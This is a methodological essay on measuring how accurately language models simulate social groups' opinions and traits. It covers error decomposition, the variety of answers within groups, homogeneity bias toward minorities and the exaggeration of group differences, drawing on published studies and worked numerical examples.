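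Noise in the survey explains little of the gap. Eriksson and colleagues had a median of 54 ratings for each society and scenario. They compared two halves of the respondents and estimated that a model with perfect knowledge would reach a correlation of about .90 across societies. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the models' correlations only to between .26 and .40. The samples were unrepresentative and mostly students, but asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general barely helped. Asking in local languages raised the correlation by .04 to .12 in the 16 societies where they tried it.

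The averages combine very different results for individual behaviours. GPT-5's correlation across societies was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but only .07 for talking. In all four models, the order was more accurate for behaviour that people consider vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences of this kind, although 15 behaviours are too few to be sure.

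The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach described the underlying problem long before language models existed. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that became a much-cited article in 1955, considered a judge who predicts how several people will answer several questions. Cronbach showed that the judge's squared error is the sum of four parts. The same algebra works for a model that estimates several attributes of several groups, provided the attributes are on a common scale. Let *e* be the error for one group on one attribute, *g* the average error for that group, *a* the average error for that attribute and *m* the average of all errors. Then the mean of *e*² is the sum of these terms:

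| Cronbach's name | Term | What the model has to know to keep it small |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | *m*² | The overall level of the answers |
| Differential elevation | Mean of (*g* − *m*)² | Which groups score higher on everything |
| Stereotype accuracy | Mean of (*a* − *m*)² | Which attributes are common among people in general |
| Differential accuracy | Mean of (*e* − *g* − *a* + *m*)² | Which groups are unusual, and on which attributes |

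Cronbach's term "stereotype accuracy" is misleading here because it means knowing what people in general are like. Knowing how a particular group differs from people in general is called "differential accuracy". An uncorrected profile correlation combines the two, and general knowledge can account for most of the correlation.

Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average profile. For each attribute, they subtract the model's average estimate across all groups from each of its estimates, subtract the true average from each true figure, and correlate what remains. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compared people's self-descriptions with someone else's descriptions of them for 4,115 pairs, and a similar correction lowered the mean correlation from .57 to .41. The average profile can differ between populations, so *Trait emotion regulation similarity and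 well-being*, a study of couples, subtracted separate averages for men and women. Likewise, a researcher testing whether a model can tell Laotians from Thais should subtract the average for Southeast Asia rather than for the world.

Uncorrected scores can also falsely suggest that a model has learned more about some groups than others. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* points out that a judge who knows only the average person will be fairly accurate about most people, because most people resemble the average, but least accurate about unusual people. This matters for the claim that models have learned most about rich Western societies. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, errors were smaller in more developed societies (correlations between −.52 and −.77), but those societies also had more typical norms and larger differences between scenarios. Adjusting for these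 two properties removed most or all of the pattern.

Eriksson and colleagues then subtracted each scenario's average and measured how much of each society's remaining deviation the models reproduced. The models reproduced 18 to 29 percent for Western societies and 26 to 44 percent for Asian ones, and all four did better on the Asian societies. Development and the size of the differences between scenarios are too closely related to separate cleanly. Even so, these results give no sign that the models reproduce what is distinctive in Western norms better than what is distinctive in Asian ones.

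### GPT-4's Americans and South Koreans

The 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 filled in a personality questionnaire as an American or a South Korean is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the choice of correlation matters. These are the average scores on a scale from 2 to 14, with each nationality answering in its own language:

| Trait | Real Americans | GPT-4's Americans | Real Koreans | GPT-4's Koreans | Real gap | GPT-4's gap |
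|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 8.88 | 10.04 | 8.47 | 9.60 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Agreeableness | 10.46 | 11.99 | 9.50 | 11.25 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Conscientiousness | 10.80 | 12.57 | 9.42 | 11.57 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Emotional stability | 9.66 | 10.10 | 8.36 | 9.56 | 1.30 | 0.54 |
| Openness | 10.76 | 11.43 | 8.46 | 10.71 | 2.30 | 0.72 |

Niszczota and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had replicated the differences between the two countries, because its simulated Americans scored higher on all five traits, as real Americans do. But a model could get all five directions right just by giving Americans higher scores on everything. When GPT-4 simulated both nationalities in Korean, it reversed the difference in agreeableness.

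Besides scoring both nationalities too high, GPT-4 put the largest gap between them in conscientiousness, when the largest real gap is in openness. Its answers were also less internally consistent than real people's. The questionnaire's two-question emotional stability scale had a reliability of .73 among real Americans but only .19 in GPT-4's English answers.

The profile correlations calculated from these averages are high, at .88 for Americans and .87 for Koreans, but nearly all of the match comes from what people in the two countries have in common, such as describing themselves as more agreeable than extraverted. GPT-4's simulated Americans correlate .85 with real Koreans, almost as well as its simulated Koreans do. After subtracting the average of the two countries, the correlation drops to .44. With only two groups, the corrected profiles are mirror images of each other, so both countries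 give the same correlation, and five traits are too few to distinguish a correlation of .44 from chance.

Niszczota and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 was repeating national stereotypes, because those stereotypes tend to be inaccurate and would not have helped it match the real scores. They proposed testing whether models are most accurate where human stereotypes are accurate. A model that relies on stereotypes should, for example, describe personality differences between men and women better than differences between nations.

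This prediction is sensible, but confirming it would not be conclusive. People and models could both be right about men and women because the real differences are easy to observe and widely published. A more informative test would check whether the model shares a mistake that most people make in the same direction, such as misjudging how far apart American partisans are. GPT-4's low score for Korean conscientiousness is slight evidence against simple copying, since it matches the questionnaire results and not the country's hard-working image.

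### Hundreds of small groups at once

In *Population Fidelity* (2026), da Silva, Lukk and colleagues propose separate scores for how close a model is to each group, how much it makes the groups differ, and whether it makes the right groups differ. They used four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, left-right political position, attendance at religious services and trust in other people. The data came from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States, and were collected in three periods between 1995 and 2018. They split the respondents by country, period, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, which gave 687 groups, or 639 for the political question.

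All the scores rely on the normalized earth mover's distance between two sets of answers. With *K* ordered options, this distance is the sum of the gaps between the two cumulative distributions, divided by *K* − 1.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and the survey's for the same group |
| Adaptability | *R* or 1/*R*, whichever is smaller, where *R* is the median distance between pairs of groups in the model's answers divided by the same median in the survey |
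| Structure | Spearman's correlation between the model's and the survey's distances for all pairs of groups, with negative values set to 0 |
| Total | Cube root of accuracy × adaptability × structure |

The total is the product of the three scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. With an ordinary average, high accuracy could make up for showing differences between the wrong groups.

The five invented groups show how the scores behave. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the distance between two sets of answers is just the difference between their averages divided by 4, the length of the scale. The last row adds a model that reverses the true order, giving A the average that belongs to E, B the average that belongs to D, and so on:

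| Model | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Total | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | .92 | .33 | .97 | .67 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | .80 | 1.00 | .31 | .63 | −0.6 |
| Model 3 | .90 | .50 | 1.00 | .77 | 1.0 |
| Mirror image | .80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .93 | −1.0 |

The mirror image gets the best total even though only C is in the right place. The structure score compares only distances, and A and E are equally far apart whichever is higher. A completely reversed order would therefore get a perfect score, whereas Da Silva and colleagues interpret slightly negative scores as a sign that a model's structure is absent rather than reversed. Anyone who uses this method should also report an ordinary rank correlation. A structure score near zero still counts against a model, because a model with the right order would normally score well above zero.

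Most of the structure scores were near zero. Da Silva and colleagues tested six open models, each as released and after two kinds of extra training, along with GPT-5.6 Terra and two sets of answers from the older model Mixtral. They read answers from token probabilities and also had the models choose an option, except for GPT-5.6 Terra, which only chose options. This gave 164 combinations of model variant, question and method. Median accuracy was .83 and median structure was .06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 combinations. Among the models as released, nine combinations had larger differences between groups than the survey, but only one of these had a structure score above .1.

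Da Silva and colleagues compared the .83 accuracy with that of a baseline that ignores demographics and gives every group the survey average. The baseline matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 combinations. In the median combination, the model's error was more than one and a half times the baseline's.

The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the true average, which the models had to estimate. But a researcher can estimate that average with a small survey. *Synthetic social data* (2025) found that even very small or skewed samples of people came closer to World Values Survey results than the answers of six language models did.

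Cronbach's algebra gives another reason why the baseline does so well. If a judge's estimates correlate *r* with the truth, the squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is *r* times the true one. Suppose a teacher's estimates of pupils' IQs correlate .40 with the real scores, which have a standard deviation of 16. The estimates should then have a standard deviation of 6.4. If they are as spread out as the real scores, the mean squared error is 2(1 − .40), or 1.2 times the variance of IQ. Giving every pupil the average would produce an error equal to the variance. A judge whose estimates are as spread out as the true values needs a correlation above .50 to beat one who gives everyone the average. A model that orders groups poorly can therefore become less accurate by distinguishing between them.

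Some of the shortfall in structure must be sampling noise, since a group needed only 20 respondents and had about 39 on average. Da Silva and colleagues don't estimate how much, but a rough calculation is possible for the question about trust, which has two options. With 39 respondents, the standard error of a share is at most 8 points. The baseline's accuracy on this question is .867, so the groups' shares are on average 13.3 points from the centre. If the shares are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 17 points, and noise makes up almost a quarter of their variance.

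Under these assumptions, a model that knew every true share would get a structure score of about .7. If it chose options instead of stating probabilities, its answers would be equally noisy, and the limit would be about .5. Noise therefore lowers the score considerably, but not to .06. GPT-5.6 Terra's total of .726 for religious attendance confirms this, because it implies a structure score of at least .46. Future studies could measure the limit directly. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), for example, drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the same human respondents to see how much two human surveys would differ by chance, and reported how far the models' errors exceeded that difference.

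The study covers only four questions and five countries, none of them in Africa or Asia, so it can't show whether models do worse on groups with little coverage in the training text. All the prompts were in English, and the categories were coarse, with three levels of education, for instance. The models also answered in persona, but Eriksson and colleagues asked stronger models directly and still found only weak correlations across societies.

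Da Silva and colleagues also tested whether cultural fine-tuning, which is extra training on a country's survey answers, improves the pattern. They trained the six open models on German or Mexican answers to 50 other questions from the World Values Survey, plus paraphrases. Mexican training moved the models' average answers for Mexico .038 closer to the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it didn't help the models reproduce the differences between groups of Mexicans. Structure hardly changed, median adaptability fell from .62 to .42, and the total fell by .01 on average. German training moved the average answers for Germany further from the real ones.

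This kind of training gives the model one target answer per question for the whole country, which probably explains why differences within the country shrank. Da Silva and colleagues therefore trained one small model on the answers of separate American subgroups. That didn't carry over to groups in the five countries, and the total score fell in six of eight tests. Training the same model on whole countries' distributions of answers worked better, raising the median total from .26 to .33. However, the training data included the questions about happiness and trust for four of the five countries.

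## Measuring whether the model sees enough variety within each group

A model can estimate a group's average exactly and still be wrong about how its members differ. Take group C from the invented survey, whose true average is 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of people who chose each answer, and the percentages the three models might give if a researcher asked for the whole distribution:

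| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 3 | 10 | 30 | 38 | 19 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Model 1 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.00 | 2.02 |
| Model 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 4.2 | 1.60 | 0.72 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

Model 3 has the right average but describes a group in which everyone chooses 3 or 4, although almost a third of the real people chose something else. Model 1's average is only partly accurate, but its spread is right. Judd and Park use the term "dispersion inaccuracy" for errors about spread. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends checking a model's average and its variance separately, each against human data.

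### How people judge variety

Psychologists have studied perceived variety within groups mostly by comparing how people see their own group (the in-group) with how they see other groups (out-groups). Judd, Ryan and Park (1991), in *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability*, also tested whether these perceptions were accurate. They asked random samples of each group's members to rate themselves, and compared the variation in these ratings with the variation that other people perceived.

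People underestimated the variety in out-groups relative to the variety in their own group, which psychologists call the out-group homogeneity effect. They also overestimated how well out-group members fitted the stereotype. But whether they saw too little or too much variety overall depended on how the researchers measured it, so the result does not show that people always see too little variety in out-groups.

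People may see more variety in their own group because they divide it into more subgroups. In *Role of Meaningful Subgroups in Explaining Differences in Perceived Variability*, Park, Ryan and Judd (1992) asked business and engineering students to describe both majors. Students named more subgroups for their own major, and the tendency to see the other major as less varied disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of subgroups.

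Some groups may also be more varied than others in reality. Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002) call the out-group effect consistent but not universal, and present evidence that more powerful groups are actually more variable. A model that describes managers as more varied than their assistants could therefore be right, and checking this requires a separate measure of how much the members of each group differ.

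A language model has no out-groups of its own, but it could pick up the effect from text that outsiders wrote.

### What can fool the measures

The simplest measure for models is the standard deviation ratio, which is the model's standard deviation divided by the real group's. For group C, it is 1.00 for Model 1, 1.60 for Model 2 and 0.49 for Model 3. A high ratio doesn't guarantee realistic variety. Model 2 has the highest ratio, but it gives only two different answers and leaves out the middle of the scale, where most people are.

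The ratio also depends on the average. On a scale from 1 to 5, a group with average *m* can't have a standard deviation above √((*m* − 1)(5 − *m*)). Model 3 estimates group E's average at 4.8, which limits its standard deviation for E to 0.87, so its error about the average forces it to underestimate the true standard deviation of 1. For a yes-or-no question, the share who say yes completely determines the standard deviation, so the ratio gives no information beyond the error in the share.

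Entropy measures how evenly the answers are distributed over the options. The formula is −Σ*p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of people who chose an option. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same option and 2.32 if five options are equally common. It detects Model 2's lack of variety, but it ignores the order of the options, so a group split evenly between 3 and 4 has the same entropy as a group split evenly between 1 and 5. A model that answers at random gets the highest score. Small surveys give entropies that are too low because rare answers may not turn up.

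For stories and other free text, researchers usually measure semantic similarity. A second program, called an encoder, turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. To find the cosine similarity of two texts, researchers multiply their vectors number by number, add up the results, and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A high average over all pairs of texts suggests that the model keeps writing much the same thing.

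Texts can score as similar because they share wording, even when their content differs. If every text begins "As a Hispanic woman", the texts will score as similar whatever follows, so researchers should remove such phrases first. The encoder, which learned from human text, may also place texts about some groups closer together than their content warrants. A similarity score, like a standard deviation, needs to be compared with one from human data, but few researchers have collected texts that real members of the groups wrote in response to the same prompt.

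### How settings and prompts shrink the spread

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent and "no" 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, about 60 of 100 runs will produce "yes". At 0.5, about 69 will. At 0, all 100 will, so a researcher who uses that setting will find that every group appears unanimous.

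Raising the temperature does not reliably fix a lack of variety in a model's answers. In *B-score* (2025), when asked for a random digit, GPT-4o gave the same one every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1.5, it still chose 7 about 40 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected from a random choice. Letting the model see its earlier answers helped more than raising the temperature.

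Meister and colleagues' coin test showed that token probabilities have the same problem. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 gave one face of a die a probability of about 92 percent, although it surely has the information that all six faces are equally likely.

Asking for a single answer can remove variety even if the model has perfect information. Suppose 60 percent of a group supports a policy, and the model has to guess the answer of a random member. It will be right 60 percent of the time if it always guesses "support", but only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if it guesses "support" 60 percent of the time. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, prove that always choosing the most common answer is right most often, however many options there are.

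Describing each person in more detail solves only part of the problem. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that a model cannot distinguish between people with identical demographic profiles, although they may differ in tastes, skills and circumstances. If the details in the profile account for 10 percent of the variation in an answer, even the best possible predictions will vary only about 32 percent (√0.10) as much as the real answers, measured by standard deviation.

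These problems are another reason to ask for the whole distribution. If a researcher collects repeated single answers instead, a temperature of 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Sixteen groups in their own words

For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected the human texts needed for a fair comparison. They recruited 3,200 Americans through an online panel and studied 16 identities, such as Black women, White men, non-binary people, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would.

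Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered the same questions 100 times per identity, with instructions to speak as a person of that identity living in America. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Others were about political topics, such as immigration and gun regulation. For race and gender, the models also did small tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive.

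The researchers measured variety in four ways:

- the share of words and word pairs in a text that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of the other 99 texts
- the average distance between the encoded texts
- the total variance of the encoded texts
- how many points on a five-point scale the 100 answers covered, for example from conservative to liberal

The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity, on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points. When writing about being non-binary, for example, the models often described other people ignoring their pronouns, but one human participant described using both "he" and "they".

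The five-point comparison is the weakest because participants rated their own texts while GPT-3.5 rated the models' texts, so some of the gap could come from how GPT-3.5 rates. The other measures don't have this problem. Some participants probably used a chatbot, up to 8% in the sets one researcher checked, but this would make the human answers more alike and the gap smaller.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a higher temperature would increase variety. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote gibberish. These texts had more unusual words than people's texts but were still less varied on the other three measures, so a researcher who counted only unusual words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

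The 1,600 outsiders made another test possible. If a model's portrayal of a group is closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers, it may have learned about the group from the wrong people. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each question. The table shows in how many of them the model was significantly closer to the outsiders:

| Identity in the prompt | Life in America today (one question) | Politics (two questions) |
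|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |

The models were also closer to outsiders on politics in just over half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z, but there was no such pattern on the small tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that outsiders write much of the text that mentions these identities explicitly. White people, for instance, seldom mention their own race. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one of its answers focused on being unable to see crowds at the border, which is how a sighted person might imagine blindness.

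For many identities, members and outsiders didn't differ significantly, so counting a model as closer to one of them means little. Lack of variety could also affect the counts, because the average squared distance from a text to a set of texts equals its squared distance from the centre of the set plus the variance of the set. If outsiders' imitations are less varied than members' answers, a model halfway between the two centres will look closer to the outsiders. Measures that use only the nearest human text, or the average position on the scale, are less affected by this problem.

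### Subgroups that do not add up to the whole

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 with the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. They divided 6,475 respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and prompted the models with each combination. The models answered one question about abortion and one about unauthorized immigrants. The researchers used token probabilities, which do not depend on the temperature. They measured variety with the variation ratio, the share of people who don't choose the most common answer.

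This is the percentage of groups in which more than 95 percent gave the same answer:

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly 100% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was less uniform than the larger ones but also slightly less accurate. The survey percentages understate how varied the real groups are, because the groups have only about 16 respondents on average and a group with a single respondent is always unanimous. The models' shortfall in variety is therefore larger than the percentages suggest, including on abortion, where Llama 70B appears to match the survey.

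The study's measure of accuracy, the chance that the model's answer matches that of a random member of the group, is also misleading because it rewards uniform answers. With groups weighted by size, a model that reproduced the survey's abortion answers exactly would score .44, while one that always chose each group's most common answer would score .56. GPT-4 scored .49, higher than a perfect copy of the survey. On immigration, all four models scored .55, about the same as a model that gave every group the most popular answer, citizenship with conditions.

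Li and colleagues also found that the models' answers for a group did not always match their combined answers for its subgroups. In a survey the two match, because the figure for women is the weighted average of the figures for White women, Black women and so on. When the prompt specified only sex, or sex with race and education, GPT-4's main answer was that abortion should always be a woman's personal choice. When the prompt also specified religion, the combined subgroup answers mostly favoured allowing abortion only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger. Among real respondents, half chose personal choice and 23 percent chose the more restrictive answer.

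GPT-4's answers for the whole population and for the subgroups can't both be right, and the only survey data a researcher needs to discover this is the size of each subgroup. Passing this consistency test is weak evidence that a model is accurate, though. The models were more consistent about immigration largely because they gave nearly every group the same answer.

The researchers suggest combining a model's answers for subgroups to restore variety to a broad group. This widens the spread of answers but can make them less accurate. On abortion, GPT-4's accuracy for women fell from about .50 to about .35 when the researchers combined answers for the most detailed subgroups.

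Both studies attribute the problem to the way models learn to predict text, on the grounds that it rewards the most common answer. This is doubtful for the first stage of training, where the penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real shares. If 60 percent of people say yes, for example, the average penalty is 0.67 for a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent, and 1.85 for one that gives it 99 percent. Later training, which often rewards the answers that reviewers prefer, is a more likely cause, though neither study isolates its effect.

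Newer studies still find too little variety. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models received each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The standard deviation of their answers within each party ranged from 0.41 to 0.91 of the human value, while two samples of real people gave ratios between 1.00 and 1.04. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) found that, on two World Values Survey questions, several existing methods chose the same few options for nearly all their answers, although its own method came closer to the human spread.

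Combining several models may not help much, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different companies' models write very similar answers to open-ended prompts. Rescaling the answers to each question doesn't make simulated people realistic either. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, the correlations between simulated people's answers to different questions were still far from the human values after the researchers adjusted each party's answers.

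### Whether minorities get less variety than majorities

Models may show too little variety within every group, or they may show less variety within minority groups than within majority groups. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger, though people often treat the two as one.

The best-known evidence about minorities comes from *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, in which Lee, Montgomery and Lai tested GPT-3.5 in July 2023. They asked it for 30-word texts in 13 formats, such as biographies and horror stories, about men and women from four American racial or ethnic groups. They collected 500 texts for each prompt, 52,000 in all, and calculated the similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt.

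Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. This means that a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60 percent of the time. The difference from White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was only 0.04. The racial differences appeared with all seven encoder settings, but some encoders reversed the gender difference among Asian and White Americans.

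GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a minority, which partly explains why its texts about minorities were more alike. But they were still more alike when Lee and colleagues looked only at texts about hardship, or only at the other texts. The study's tiny standard errors make its results look more precise than they are, because its 13 million pairs come from 52,000 texts, each of which appears in 499 pairs.

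Most later models show the same racial pattern. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, found it in five of six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, while the sixth showed the reverse. They also tested whether next-word predictions are more certain when models write about minorities, but certainty hardly differed between groups. Changing the temperature didn't remove the gap in variety. Lutz and colleagues likewise found less varied self-descriptions for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas, and some of the most varied for men.

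However, the pattern may depend on the method. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) avoided encoders by asking GPT-4 for single words or short expressions about 18 features of everyday situations. It measured the chance that two random answers differ, which is 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is the share of each distinct answer. Answers about minorities were not less varied overall, and the direction of the difference changed with the topic and the wording. Encoders may therefore have created some of the gap in other studies, although such short answers also leave little room for variety.

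These comparisons between minorities and majorities don't check the model's texts against the real variety in each group. Suppose the real standard deviation on some attitude is 1.0 for a majority and 0.8 for a minority. If the model's texts have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4, they show less variety for the minority, but the model has halved both. If the minority's figure were 0.3 instead, the ratios of model to real standard deviation would be 0.50 for the majority and 0.38 for the minority, so the minority would have lost a larger share of its variety.

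Wang and colleagues have human answers for each group, and they found that models flatten majority groups too. They argue that flattening does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional, which could be true even if the models removed the same share of variety from every group.

To test whether minorities lose more variety, a researcher should calculate the standard deviation ratio for each group and compare the ratios. This takes larger samples than comparing averages. With 100 respondents per group and roughly normal answers, the standard error of a standard deviation is about 7 percent of its value. Two groups with ratios near 0.50 would then have to differ by about 0.10 before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 25 respondents per group, they would have to differ by about 0.20.

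## Measuring whether the model exaggerates or underestimates group differences

A model can correctly rank Poles above Swedes for churchgoing and still greatly exaggerate or underestimate the difference between them. In the invented survey of five groups, Models 1 and 3 both rank the groups correctly, but Model 1 shrinks the differences to less than a third of their real size and Model 3 doubles them.

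### The slope of belief on truth

The simplest test is to plot the model's estimate of each group's average against the true average and find the slope of the best-fitting straight line. A slope of 1 means that a true difference of one point between groups corresponds, on average, to an estimated difference of one point. A slope below 1 means that the model underestimates differences between groups, and a slope above 1 means that it exaggerates them. If the slope is negative, groups with higher true averages tend to get lower estimates.

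Each group has a true distance from the overall true average and an estimated distance from the overall estimated average. The slope is the sum of the products of these two distances across groups, divided by the sum of the squared true distances. In the invented survey, the true distances are −0.6, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and their squares add up to 1.04. Model 1's estimated distances are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The products add up to 0.32, so the slope is 0.32/1.04, or about 0.31. Model 2 has a slope of −0.69 and Model 3 has a slope of 2.

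Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the slope. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the estimates' standard deviation to that of the true averages. So a model whose estimates are twice as spread out as the true averages but correlate only .50 with them has a perfect slope of 1. Researchers should therefore also report this ratio, which is 0.31 for Model 1, 1 for Model 2 and 2 for Model 3.

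Small surveys make the slope too low, because sampling error makes the surveyed averages vary more than the true ones. The five true averages have a variance of 0.208. With 25 respondents per group, sampling error adds about 0.04. A model that gave every true average exactly would then get a slope of about 0.208/0.248, or 0.84, and would seem to underestimate the differences. Dividing the slope by the reliability of the surveyed averages, also 0.84 here, corrects this.

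### Why beliefs might enlarge real differences

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of the old idea that stereotypes exaggerate a kernel of truth. The model is based on the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. People who use it overestimate how common an attribute is in a group if the attribute distinguishes that group from others. For example, people imagine Floridians as old because Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of people over 65, even though only about 17 percent of Floridians are that old.

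Bordalo and colleagues measure how representative an attribute is by dividing its share in the group, *p*, by its share in a comparison group, *q*. In one version of their model, people's estimate of the group's share is proportional to *p*(*p*/*q*)^θ, where θ is the strength of the distortion. About 10 percent of Irish people have red hair. If the figure elsewhere is 2 percent, red hair has a ratio of 5 and all other hair colours together have a ratio of 0.92. People would then estimate the Irish share correctly if θ were 0, but would put it at about 21 percent if θ were 0.5.

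The same distortion affects beliefs about averages. American men averaged slightly higher than women on the mathematics part of the 2013 SAT, a college entrance test (531 versus 499 out of 800), but they were twice as likely to get a perfect score. Someone who gives too much weight to the top scorers will therefore exaggerate the difference between the averages.

For two groups, a single number called gamma (γ) describes the exaggeration. If *H* is the true average of the higher group and *L* that of the lower one, the believed averages are:

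- higher group: *H* + γ(*H* − *L*)
- lower group: *L* − γ(*H* − *L*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a believed gap of (1 + 2γ)(*H* − *L*). The believed gap is correct if γ is 0, twice the true gap if γ is 0.5, and smaller than the true gap if γ is negative.

This calculation assumes that both groups have the same gamma. Groups A and E have true averages of 3.0 and 4.2. Model 3 estimates them at 2.4 and 4.8, which gives a gamma of 0.5 for both, so the assumption holds. Model 1 estimates them at 3.1 and 3.5, which gives a gamma of −0.08 for A and −0.58 for E. These differ because Model 1's estimates are also too low overall. Either gamma alone would give the wrong gap, but their average, −0.33, correctly implies that the believed gap is one third the size of the true one.

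Bordalo and colleagues tested the heuristic by showing people 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. For some participants, the boys wore the same mix of colours. For others, blue shirts replaced the boys' green ones, so only girls wore green. The share of participants who picked a group's less common colour as its most common one rose from 35 to 46 percent when no one in the other group wore that colour. Results varied across experiments of this kind, but five of six samples showed an effect in the expected direction.

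If language models have a similar tendency, their estimates for one group could depend on which other group the prompt mentions. A researcher who asks about Republicans should therefore mention Democrats in every prompt or in none.

### Two American parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, calculated gamma for beliefs about Republicans and Democrats. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, on topics such as defence spending and health insurance. The survey had asked supporters of each party to place themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7, and had also asked people to place the parties. Six models placed the parties too, 20 times per question. All six had a higher average gamma than the human judges. The table shows two of them, with the gap that each gamma would imply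 if it applied to both parties:

| | Average gamma | Standard deviation across questions | Implied gap, as a multiple of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 0.44 | 1.16 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 | 4.3 |

The standard deviations are large because gamma divides the error by the true gap, which is sometimes tiny. On women's rights, the averages for the two parties' supporters were 2.83 and 2.56, only 0.27 apart. Human judges put Republicans 0.91 too high, so their gamma is more than 3. Across all ten questions, the median gamma is about 0.1 for human judges, 0.7 for GPT-4 and 1.4 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's gamma is higher than the judges' on every question except women's rights, so the difference between GPT-4 and the judges doesn't depend on one or two odd topics.

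Recalculating the gammas from the published averages shows that they describe only the Republican side, so the gap between the parties is a better measure. On the nine questions with a seven-point scale, the two parties' supporters were 1.13 points apart on average. Human judges put them 1.52 points apart (1.35 times the true gap), and GPT-3.5 put them 3.70 points apart (3.3 times). Both ratios show less exaggeration than the average gammas would indicate, but GPT-3.5 still exaggerated far more than people did.

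Some of this may not be exaggeration. Judges placed the party, but their answers were compared with where its supporters placed themselves. A party's leaders and programme can be more extreme than its average voter, so a judge could be right about the party and still get a positive gamma. This affects both people and models, and it casts more doubt on the size of the gammas than on the comparison between them.

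The age of the survey data, however, puts only the models at a disadvantage. The averages must combine many years, because nearly 35,000 supporters answered the question about liberal and conservative views, far more than take part in any single election survey. The human judges answered in those same years, but the models had to place the parties without being told a year. They probably described the parties of the 2020s, whose supporters are further apart than in earlier decades.

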